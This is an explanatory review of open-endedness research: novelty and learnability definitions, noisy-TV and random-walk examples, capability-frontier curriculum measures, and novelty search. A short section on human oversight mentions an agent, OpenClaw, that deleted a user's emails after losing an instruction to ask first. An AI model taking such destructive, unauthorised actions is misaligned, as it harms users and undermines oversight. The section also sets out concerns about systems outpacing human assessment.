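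In nature, some innovations make many others possible. The first animals with segmented bodies may have been unremarkable, but segments later allowed new ways of moving. Taylor attributes much of this to parts that have several properties at once, or that do something new in combination. Joining batteries end to end only gives a higher voltage, while a chain of amino acids can become a protein that responds to light, which makes vision possible. Most simulated worlds are too simple for this to happen. Taylor suggests giving them richer physics, or letting programs find new sources of data on the internet.

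A space can therefore grow in one sense while staying fixed in another. The laws of physics had always allowed sight and did not change when animals began to see, but Taylor says the model an observer would use to describe life had to expand. So researchers can't tell how much novelty a system can still produce just by asking whether its underlying space is fixed.

The size of a space of mazes doesn't show how much an agent can learn from it. The generator with 30 forks has a fixed space, and an agent can learn everything useful in it while a billion mazes remain unseen. If the generator could keep adding forks, the space would grow without limit, but the agent would have nothing else useful to learn. A single maze like the earlier ring, where the hand-on-the-wall method fails, would force the agent to learn something new.

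## Can open-endedness be defined by what an observer finds new and can learn?

Hughes and colleagues require two things of an open-ended system, because an observer may have nothing left to learn from endless variety. The system's later outputs must keep surprising the observer, and studying the earlier ones must make the later ones less surprising. They take the idea from Lisa Soros's remark that such a system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Sigaud and colleagues had let each observer say what counts as new, whereas Hughes and colleagues measure novelty by how badly the observer predicts what comes next.

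### The two conditions

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as mazes, designs or policies. The observer watches without interfering. After seeing the first *t* artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, artifact *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) is higher the worse the prediction matches the real artifact, and E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] is its average over any randomness in the system.

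- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Suppose someone has seen ten aircraft designs and would predict the 20th with an average loss of 3. Novelty requires that some later design, perhaps the 26th, would give this person a loss above 3 if they had still seen only the first ten. The 21st design doesn't have to be harder to predict than the 20th. Learnability is stricter, because each additional design the person sees, starting with the 11th, must lower their loss on the 20th.

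The definition correctly excludes the trivially unbounded processes. Once an observer has worked out the counting program's rule, the loss on every future number is zero, so later numbers are no harder to predict and the program fails the novelty condition. Suppose the generator of the 30-fork mazes sets the switches at random. An observer who knows the layout still has to guess 30 switches in every maze, so the loss stays the same and the mazes also fail the novelty condition. If the generator keeps adding forks, later mazes become harder to predict, but seeing the earlier switches doesn't help the observer predict the new ones, so the mazes fail the learnability condition instead.

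Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their learnability condition is rather strict. A system fails it if even one artifact leaves the observer slightly worse at predicting a later one. They suggest a weaker version in which the observer's loss need not always fall, as long as exceptions are improbable.

### A mouse, a student and an alien

The main example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new, but it can't grasp the principles, so seeing more designs doesn't help it predict the next. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands all the designs and finds none new. An aerospace engineering student finds the designs surprising and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

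With enough study, the student might come to resemble the alien, but if the designs became too advanced, the student would be no better off than the mouse.

### The noisy television

The definition also has to exclude noise. Suppose each pixel of a television showing static is black (0) or white (1) at random, and an observer predicts a pixel's brightness by averaging its values in the *t* frames seen so far. The expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/*t*, which is 0.275 after ten frames and 0.2525 after a hundred. The error falls with every frame the observer sees, so static is learnable. But an observer who has seen only ten frames has the same expected error on the millionth frame as on the eleventh, so static is not novel.

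Hughes and colleagues then add a remote control that periodically switches the television to a random channel. Each switch may bring something new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A longer history therefore doesn't generally reduce the loss, so the system isn't learnable.

The noisy television is an old problem in research on curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the first curious agents earned reward for prediction error itself, which attracted them to noise. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time instead.

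In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, agents rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach the goal every time. The television slowed their learning drastically, although some learned to reach the goal consistently in very long runs. Even a perfect model cannot predict a random channel, so the reward for changing it never runs out.

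Researchers distinguish two sources of prediction error here. In the terms of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested how well different rewards separate the two. Their agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid and learns to predict a pattern of 200 pixels in each cell. In one half of the grid each cell always shows the same pattern, and in the other half the pattern is random on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured the error on the learnable half:

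| What the agent earned reward for | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

The noise floor is the error that would remain however long the model trained. Rewarding the fall in error, a simple form of Schmidhuber's remedy, worked much better than rewarding the error itself but worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang say this is because a single before-and-after comparison is unreliable. The ranking might change elsewhere, since random movement is a strong competitor in a small grid without obstacles, but the result suggests that learnability is harder to measure than to define.

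*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) applies similar conditions to single images. The observer is a neural network that has learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. Its initial error on an image measures unfamiliarity, and the drop in error after a few steps of training on that image measures learnability. Korean characters and digits mixed with noise started with similar errors, but the error on the Korean characters fell much further. Pure noise scored close to zero. The drop in error alone scored noisy images too highly, so Ren added terms that favour a moderate initial error and a low final one.

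### Limited time and memory

Nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon. A system is finitely open-ended up to time τ if the conditions hold for *t* and *T* below τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold for any τ, however large. They put the horizon of the AdA agent at about a month. Taken literally, the finite version has a small flaw. The last artifact before τ has no later one within the horizon to exceed it, so an experimenter would have to exempt the final stretch.

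An observer's memory sets another limit. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading a snapshot of Wikipedia in order of increasing complexity. For a long time, new articles are surprising and earlier ones help the reader understand them. Eventually the reader starts to forget earlier articles, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. More reading then no longer helps, so learnability fails. If the reader keeps to a narrow subject such as elliptic-curve cryptography, the articles run out and novelty fails first.

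Hughes and colleagues offer a second definition based on compression, which people use to get around their limited memories. The observer encodes each artifact in as few bits as possible, given the artifacts seen so far. Novelty means that some later artifact always needs more bits, and learnability means that a longer history always reduces the bits an artifact needs. A maze with 30 random forks takes 30 bits for someone who knows the layout, while a maze that follows a known rule takes almost none. The code may drop details as long as the reconstruction stays within a set error. Hughes and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

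### Can the verdict be objective?

The first reply to the charge of subjectivity is to fix the observer. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on images and text as a stand-in for a human viewer. It scores a simulation by how much each image differs, in the model's internal representation, from the most similar earlier image. Anyone with the same model can reproduce the score. However, the score measures only novelty, not whether earlier images help anyone predict later ones.

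The other reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. Hughes and colleagues point to Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. If reasonable observers are those whose predictions eventually approximate this method, they should come to the same verdicts. Hughes and colleagues present this as an open question.

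One problem with the proposal is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Another is that the ideal predictor has unlimited time to calculate. The rules of Go fit into a short program, and so does a procedure that would find perfect play given enough time. Perfect play would therefore hold few surprises for the ideal predictor, although people have studied the game for centuries and still learn from it. Two ideal predictors could also judge the same artifacts differently if their loss functions emphasized different features.

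### A random walk passes both conditions

Hughes and colleagues do not consider random walks, and the calculations in the rest of this discussion of the two conditions are this report's own. A marker starts at zero on a line. At each step it moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance *s*, independent of earlier moves. The artifacts are the marker's successive positions, and the loss is the squared error.

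Since the moves average zero, the best prediction of any later position is the current one. The error in predicting position *T* from position *t* is then the sum of the *T* − *t* moves in between. The variances of independent moves add up, so

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = (*T* − *t*) × *s*.

With *s* = 1, the expected losses are:

| | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 | Position 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
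| After seeing 1 position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After seeing 2 positions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After seeing 3 positions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The numbers increase along every row, which satisfies novelty, and decrease down every column, which satisfies learnability. The random walk is therefore open-ended for this observer. If the moves follow a bell curve, the walk also meets the compression version of the definition, because encoding a position at a fixed precision takes one more bit each time *T* − *t* quadruples.

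But an observer gains no skill by watching the walk. Someone who has watched a million moves predicts the next one no better than someone who has watched one. The loss on position 8 falls only because the observer is predicting it from fewer steps away. Similarly, a forecaster predicts Sunday's weather better on Saturday than on Tuesday without having become a better forecaster.

### Does the choice of loss solve the problem?

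Hughes and colleagues could reply that squared error in position was the wrong loss. Their two conditions don't mention interest because the loss is meant to capture it. A research student who reads a laboratory's papers may study the methods and ignore the font, so a suitable loss would ignore the font too. An observer of the random walk who cared only about the rule behind the moves could score predictions of that rule, and the walk would offer nothing new once the observer knew *s*.

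This gives the right answer, but only because the observer chose a loss that leads to it. Hughes and colleagues do require the observer to fix the loss without knowing the system, and to treat predictions and artifacts alike. Otherwise an observer could discard the real artifacts and score invented ones. Squared error in position meets both requirements, and some people have good reason to use it. For example, an investor may care a great deal about where a share price will be, even if the price moves like a random walk. Zhu and Van Roy object more broadly that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is becoming more capable.

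Hughes and colleagues also mention subtracting an estimate of the irreducible noise from the loss, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues do. This works for the plain random walk. At time *t* nobody can predict any of the coming moves, so the whole loss is noise. Subtracting it leaves zero everywhere, so neither condition is met.

The subtraction doesn't work if the marker drifts to one side at an unknown average rate. The observer can estimate the drift from the first *t* moves with a variance of *s*/*t*. The error in that estimate then affects each of the *T* − *t* remaining moves, which adds (*T* − *t*)² × *s*/*t* to the expected squared error. More data would reduce this added error, so it remains after the subtraction. With *s* = 1 and *t* = 100, it is 100 for position 200 and 8,100 for position 1,000. Because it rises with *T* and falls with *t*, the drifting walk meets both conditions indefinitely,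 although the observer has only one number to learn, the drift rate.

### Ever smaller surprises

The novelty condition sets no minimum size for an increase in the loss. Suppose that at each step the marker moves halfway back to zero and then makes a random move with variance 1. The temperature of a room with a thermostat behaves somewhat like this. The expected squared error is 1 for the next position, 1.25 for the one after, then 1.3125 and 1.328, and it approaches 4/3 without reaching it. There is always a slightly less predictable position further ahead, and predictions of any given position always improve as its time gets closer. The marker therefore meets the definition even though it hovers around zero forever.

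Requiring a minimum increase would exclude this process, but somebody would have to choose the minimum. This requirement would also exclude every loss with an upper limit, such as the share of games an agent loses.

The loss can measure skill, as it does in *ROTATE* (2025), which trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The artifacts are generated teammates, and the observer is the learning agent. The loss is the agent's regret, which is the gap between the score a teammate could reach with its best partner and the score it reaches with the agent. This improves on predicting positions, because a teammate produces high regret only if another partner could do better with it than the agent does.

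*ROTATE* claims novelty "by construction" because its generator trains each new teammate to maximize the current agent's regret. This doesn't establish novelty as Hughes and colleagues define it, which requires an agent frozen at any earlier time to do worse and worse with some of the later teammates. The generator targets only the latest agent, and a teammate that is hard for that agent might be easy for an older one. In most of the games, the peak regret caused by new teammates also tended to decline over training. In one food-gathering game, the maximum score is 0.5, so regret cannot keep growing by any fixed amount.

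The evidence for learnability is better. Agents from later in training scored higher with a separate set of test teammates, so they had become better at cooperating with unfamiliar teammates. But these scores are averages over a fixed set, while the learnability condition covers every future teammate the generator produces.

### What this means for human oversight

Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers because the aim is to produce things that people value. But people can follow a system only so far. An average Go player can learn from a program until its moves become so unusual that the player no longer sees how to use them. The program is then no longer open-ended for that player, although it may still be for a professional.

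The same could happen with scientific results or software. If the artifacts become too complex for people to grasp their significance, people can no longer give informed oversight. The system also stops being open-ended for them, by definition, because they can't learn from it. An AI observer with a larger memory might still find it open-ended. Hughes and colleagues therefore want systems that "bring human observers along", either through tools that explain what a system has produced or through designs that teach people as they go.

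Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition and see a danger in novelty itself. Whenever people assess an open-ended system, some of its future artifacts will be harder to predict than those they have considered. Evidence that today's artifacts are safe may therefore reveal little about the safety of later ones. They cite OpenClaw, an agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask first. That failure came from the lost instruction, not from increasing novelty, so it does little to support this argument.

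An unpredictable artifact isn't necessarily harmful either, as the random walk illustrates. But the argument is a reason not to rely on a single safety check before release. As long as the system remains learnable, people who keep studying its output can get better at anticipating what comes next, so repeated checks have a better chance of catching problems. Once they can no longer keep up, the system stops being open-ended for them, but it can keep producing artifacts they can't assess.

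## How is the frontier of an agent's abilities measured?

The random walk passed both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, although watching it does not make anyone better at anything. One remedy is to judge novelty by what the agent in training can learn to do, rather than by what an outside observer can learn to predict. Under this *frontier criterion*, a generated task counts as novel only if the current agent cannot yet do it reliably but can learn to do it starting from its current abilities. The tasks that qualify make up the agent's *capability frontier*.

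For an agent that always follows one wall, none of the 30-fork mazes is novel, but the ring maze is novel if the agent can learn another way through. Judging novelty this way requires finding out whether the agent can learn to solve the ring maze, not deciding whether the maze is interesting. Failure so far doesn't settle this, because the agent may need only a little more practice or may never succeed.

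### Where the idea comes from

In the 1930s the psychologist Lev Vygotsky compared what a child can do alone with what the child can do with help from an adult or a more capable classmate. He called the gap the zone of proximal development, and thought that teaching should aim at it. Machine-learning papers often use the term for the looser idea that a task should be neither too easy nor too hard.

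In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a curious agent when its prediction errors shrink. In 2007 Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer linked curiosity to "learning progress", which includes improvement in a learner's ability to reach goals, according to *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025). *MAGELLAN* also reports that in several recent experiments, people who were free to choose what to learn tracked their own progress and used it to decide.

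In their argument for open-ended exploration, Jiang and colleagues want a learning system to look for challenges at the boundary of its abilities and concentrate on the tasks where it has "the most potential to improve". If the system also retains its old solutions, they expect it to become steadily more general, meaning that it performs adequately on more tasks without getting worse at the others. This potential concerns future performance, so researchers have to estimate it from something they can measure now.

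### Four measures

Let *p* be the agent's current success rate on a task, and *p*\* the best success rate that any agent could reach on it.

- **Middle band:** keep the task if *p* lies between two limits. Carlos Florensa and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9 in 2018, and *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses those limits as a standard of comparison.
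- **Variance:** *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5.
- **Learning progress:** *p* after some practice minus *p* before it.
- **Regret:** *p*\* − *p*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive reason for using the variance. The agent needs some successes to learn from, and *p* is its chance of success. It also needs room to improve, and 1 − *p* is the most its success rate could rise. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the expected improvement. Several papers call this product "learnability", but it only measures how inconsistent the agent currently is.

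The following five tasks show how the measures differ. The agent practises each task for the same length of time, and the table gives variance and regret before practice.

| Task | *p* before | *p* after | Best possible | In the 0.1–0.9 band | Variance | Learning progress | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | no | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frontier | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | yes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
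| Too hard for now | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | no | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The band and the variance don't distinguish the frontier task from the coin. As the agent improves with practice, the variance of the frontier task falls to 0.21 while that of the coin stays at 0.25, so a generator that always chose the task with the highest variance would then set coin guessing forever. The intuitive argument fails here because it takes 1 − *p* as the room for improvement. The coin's real room for improvement is *p*\* − *p*, which is zero.

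Regret correctly gives the coin and the impossible task a score of zero. But it gives the highest score to the task that is too hard for now, where the agent has almost everything to learn but almost never succeeds, so it has few successes to learn from. Computing regret also requires knowing *p*\*, which is unknown for most tasks.

Learning progress is positive only for the frontier task. It can be calculated only after the agent has practised a task, so researchers usually use recent progress to predict future progress. The estimates are also noisy. Suppose researchers measure the success rate from ten attempts before practice and ten after. For the coin, luck alone would produce an average change of about 0.18 up or down, nearly as large as the real gain on the frontier task. A hundred attempts each time would reduce this to about 0.06, but take ten times as many attempts. Many methods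 use the absolute change so that they also detect forgetting, but then the lucky rises and falls don't cancel out.

Learning progress also doesn't distinguish a task that is too hard for now from an impossible one, since it is zero for both. This doesn't matter when choosing what to practise today, but practice on other tasks may bring the hard one within reach, so it has to be retested repeatedly.

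### A second agent as a test

PAIRED, the method in which a second agent helps to judge generated mazes, does not require *p*\*, because Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the second agent's score minus the learner's. If the second agent has already practised the five tasks and reached the success rates in the "after" column, the estimated regret is 0.2 for the frontier task and zero for the other four. This is the same as learning progress, except that the second agent has done the practising.

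The estimate works because the second agent is still learning. A perfect second agent would give the true regret, and the generator would go back to setting tasks that are far too hard. Dennis and colleagues add that if quick solutions earn extra reward, the generator does best by setting the easiest task that the second agent can do but the learner fails. They connect this with Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, although the second agent never helps the learner and only shows that an agent at a similar stage can do the task.

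To reduce noise, they actually subtract the learner's average score on each maze from the second agent's best score. With eight runs each, the coin would get an estimated regret of about 0.5, because at least one of the second agent's eight guesses is almost certain to be right. This matters much less in a maze, because a lucky run to the goal shows a route that an agent can learn to repeat.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents whose generator only tried to make them fail and zero percent for agents trained on random walls. In another maze, the figures were 18 percent, zero and zero. They also prove that if the generator and both agents reach an equilibrium, the learner's policy minimizes its worst-case regret, but they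 acknowledge that training may never reach one.

### Why constant failure and constant success teach nothing

The middle of the range also matters for training language models to reason. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts the same question several times and a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125, so the right answer scores 0.875 above it and the wrong ones 0.125 below. Training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every difference is zero and the question doesn't change the model.

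*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability that *G* attempts at a question all succeed or all fail as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, this is 0.8 percent at *p* = 0.5, 43 percent at *p* = 0.1 and 85 percent at *p* = 0.02. More attempts make hard questions more useful: at *p* = 0.02, 64 attempts would all have the same result only 27 percent of the time. What counts as the frontier therefore depends partly on how much computing time the trainer has.

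*Actor-Curator* (2026) calculates the average size of the training signal when the algorithm also divides the differences by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. The result is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which peaks at 0.5 like the variance but falls more slowly. At *p* = 0.1 it is still at 60 percent of its maximum, while the variance is at 36 percent. Measuring how much each question changes the model would be more direct, but *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out that this takes much more computation and can favour some kinds of question for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, such as the length of the answers.

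The trainer has to estimate *p* before choosing a question, and a predicted success rate of 0.5 can be misleading. *Goldilocks RL* describes a predictor that cannot distinguish very easy questions from very hard ones. If half the questions have *p* = 0.02 and half have *p* = 0.98, the predictor will give 0.5 for all of them, yet 85 percent of groups will produce no signal. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains a separate model to predict how much the results in a group will vary, instead of the success rate.

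### Comparisons in games and navigation

Running many attempts at every task takes a lot of compute, so some methods use a number that the agent already produces. Many agents learn to predict how much reward they are about to collect. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores each game level by the average error in this prediction. The error is small on levels the agent always fails, because it learns to expect failure, and larger on levels where it sometimes succeeds, because the prediction is often wrong.

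Researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels, with ten runs per game. On a scale where agents that chose levels at random averaged 100 on the test, agents that favoured levels with large errors scored 128. Agents that used a version of learning progress, based on the slope of recent scores on each level, scored only 103. This method helped in some games but substantially lowered scores in others, such as StarPilot, where the raw score fell from 26.8 to 19.8. The weak result is probably due more to the difficulty of estimating a slope from a few noisy scores than to learning progress itself.

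Scores also go out of date, because each one measures the agent as it was when it last played the level. Jiang and colleagues found that their method beat random choice only if the agent also returned to levels it hadn't played for a long time.

Later work treated prediction errors of this kind as estimates of regret, and *No Regrets* tested whether they are. Rutherford and colleagues used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses distance sensors to find its way around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and calculated two popular estimates for each. One did not correlate with *p*(1 − *p*) and correlated slightly with the success rate itself. The other correlated weakly with *p*(1 − *p*), but with so much scatter that many mastered levels scored highly. Agents trained using these estimates therefore spent much of their time on levels they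 could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its own reward badly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

Their alternative measures the success rate, *p*, directly. By default it tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), and draws half of the next training levels from these. To compare methods, they generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again so that bad luck didn't decide the result. Averaged over all the levels, the methods did about equally well with a single robot. On the worst levels, the agents trained on levels with high *p*(1 − *p*) did clearly better than those trained on random levels or by the regret estimates. They were also the most robust on the worst levels in grid mazes, although most methods did about equally well on mazes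 designed by people.

Rutherford and colleagues also tried something close to true regret. If every level is solvable, *p*\* is 1 and regret is 1 − *p*. Training on the levels with the highest regret worked as well as using the variance, but only when they removed unsolvable levels first. Without that filter, 1 − *p* was highest for the impossible levels and the agents did badly. This result favours regret more than the five tasks do, perhaps because few solvable levels in JaxNav are far beyond an agent that has learned to solve most of the others. However, they cite other work in which training on true regret stagnated.

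All their tasks were deterministic and could end only in success or failure, and they limit their method to such tasks. Their results therefore don't show how well it would work on anything like the coin.

### Estimating progress on thousands of goals

*MAGELLAN* tests learning progress on a set of goals that are mostly impossible. Gaven and colleagues built a text-based world called Little-Zoo, in which a small language model learns to pick things up, grow plants, and raise herbivores and carnivores. Growing a lion takes a chain of steps that starts with water, so it is impossible in a scene without water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 percent were impossible and only 25 involved carnivores.

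The agent made 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal. Twenty attempts are far too few to measure progress on each goal separately. Pausing training regularly to test the agent is more accurate. Gaven and colleagues did this in a separate comparison, running 2,048 tests on each group of goals for every 1,000 training attempts.

*MAGELLAN* instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of the goal and the scene. It keeps older versions of this predictor and measures absolute learning progress as the difference between the current prediction and an older one. If the agent gets better at growing one plant, the predicted success rate for similar plants rises too, even if the agent hasn't practised growing them. The share of goals the agent chooses at random shrinks from 100 to 20 percent, and it chooses the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

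Over eight runs per method, *MAGELLAN* was the only method without expert-made groups of goals to reach 90 percent success in every category. Agents that chose goals at random, or that tracked progress on each goal separately, did not. A method that measured learning progress using expert-made groups learned faster than *MAGELLAN*, because one group contained all the impossible goals and the agent could easily ignore it. On unseen goals, *MAGELLAN*'s predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 with expert-made groups.

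The experiment shows that learning progress can work when most tasks are impossible, as long as an estimate for one goal carries over to similar ones. But *MAGELLAN* placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered that category. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so the experiment didn't test whether learning progress ignores random outcomes, its main advantage over variance.

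### Choosing questions for language models

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) applied the variance to mathematics questions. In their standard set-up, the language model attempts each candidate question eight times and trains on the quarter with the highest *p*(1 − *p*). They compared this with ordinary training, using three training algorithms and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and ORZ57K (a larger mixture).

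| Algorithm and questions | Test accuracy without selection | With selection | Reduction in training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares how many steps each method took to reach the best accuracy of ordinary training. It leaves out the time spent trying the extra questions, which lengthened a PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so the 2.5-fold reduction in steps on MATH is closer to a twofold reduction in time. VinePPO already makes many attempts per question, so trying the extra questions added only about 2.5 percent to its time.

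Foster and colleagues also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from a single training step cannot exceed a quantity proportional to the variance. This explains why a model learns little from low-variance questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn from high-variance ones. In their example, which is much like the coin, someone flips a coin and asks the model whether it came up heads or tails. They also gave a heavily trained model questions that it still answered inconsistently. It hardly improved, perhaps because it was too small or because it forgot old answers as it learned new ones.

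A fixed set of questions eventually runs short of useful ones. On GSM8K, as accuracy on the training questions approached 95 percent, Foster and colleagues had to try eight times as many questions as they needed, up from four times. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) instead generate new questions by adjusting the settings of a program that writes puzzles, such as the number of dice in a probability problem. For each problem they count the successes *s* in *n* attempts and define regret as 1 − *s*/*n* if the model succeeded at least once, and zero otherwise. A single success proves that the problem is solvable, so they don't need to know *p*\* in advance.

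With eight attempts, the task that is too hard for now would score about 0.07 on average under this measure, instead of its true regret of 0.99. The measure peaks at a success rate of about 0.26, so it favours harder problems than the variance does. It would still give the coin about 0.5, because a lucky guess counts as proof that the task is solvable. This matters less for problems with exact numerical answers, which are hard to guess.

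Faro and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the dice problems, training a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. They averaged accuracy over four runs.

| How the training problems were chosen | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed settings, chosen at random | 31.9% |
| Fixed settings, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
| Random new settings added, chosen by regret | 33.5% |
| Small changes to existing settings, chosen at random | 47.1% |
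| Small changes to existing settings, chosen by regret | 62.5% |
| Full method, with small changes and random new settings | 71.8% |

Choosing by regret made no difference while the settings stayed fixed, but it raised accuracy from 47.1 to 62.5 percent once the program could make small changes to them. The version that chose by regret also made more changes to problems of middling difficulty, which may account for part of the gain. The strongest outside method tested reached 33.3 percent, and the standard methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps. The gains were smaller on some other tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles, where the full method reached 50.9 percent after 200 steps and the best alternative reached 44.7 percent.

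### When the success rate is zero

A success rate can also miss progress that hasn't yet led to a success. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. The team had learned to gain a clear advantage in numbers, but then lost to the last enemy. Because its win rate was 0 percent, the battle was outside the middle band and had zero variance and zero learning progress, just as an impossible task would.

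Pantè and colleagues showed recordings of the battles to a model that can interpret video and asked it what the team should practise next. It recommended the same battle again, and the win rate rose to about 80 percent. The researchers report that across their experiments, choosing tasks from video worked better than relying on numerical scores or on text alone. Their method brings back an outside judge, which may misidentify promising tasks. But the judge only has to suggest what to practise, and practice then shows whether the agents can learn it.

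## How can a new task be judged novel by what current agents can do?

An agent that always follows one wall fails in the ring maze, and also in a bigger ring, a square ring and a ring with an extra dead end. If it can learn to solve one of these mazes, it can probably learn to solve them all, so they all lie on its capability frontier. But once it has learned one, it has little left to learn from the others. A task generator therefore also needs a way to tell whether its tasks differ in any way that matters. A later version of POET compares tasks by how a whole group of agents performs on them.

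### Novelty search

Their approach grew out of an evolutionary algorithm called novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a robot through mazes in which some dead ends lead close to the goal. An algorithm that rewards robots for finishing near the goal tends to get stuck in those dead ends. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. It keeps an archive of unusual past behaviours and gives each new behaviour *x* the score

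ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. Suppose a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops. If *k* is 3 and the nearest earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 7 cells away, the new robot scores 4. After many robots have stopped in the same dead end, stopping there scores almost nothing, and the algorithm favours robots that end up elsewhere.

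Novelty search found the goal in significantly fewer attempts than the algorithm that rewarded getting close to it. In a second experiment it produced two-legged robots that walked further, although it never rewarded walking.

But someone has to choose the distance measure, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it "must be fitted to the domain". A measure based only on where a robot stops would not count a much shorter route to an old spot as new, while one based on the whole route would count two robots as different if they wobbled differently down the same corridor. The choice is manageable for one maze, but a generator that invents new kinds of task would need a new distance measure for each kind.

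### A pass mark instead of a distance

Evolution in nature produces variety without measuring novelty at all. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, call a pass mark of this sort a minimal criterion, and propose four conditions that they think any open-ended evolving system must meet:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
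2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in principle may limit how large and complex individuals can become.

The criterion does not rank the individuals that pass. Soros and Stanley argue that ranking them would risk eliminating some that look unpromising but would later lead to something new.

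They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world whose creatures must find a place that matches their own colours and settle there. Each settled creature adds its colours to the world, creating new places for later creatures to settle. In half the runs, the researchers prevented the creatures from sensing each other, so only the original background and borders could provide a match. After 50,000 reproductions, the creatures in the normal runs had diversified and spread across the world, while those in the altered runs had not. The average variance in the creatures' positions was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the altered ones. In a second world, the figures were 1,579 and 625. This is good evidence that the second condition matters in Chromaria. The experiment did not test the other three conditions, and it doesn't show whether the normal runs would have kept producing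 variety.

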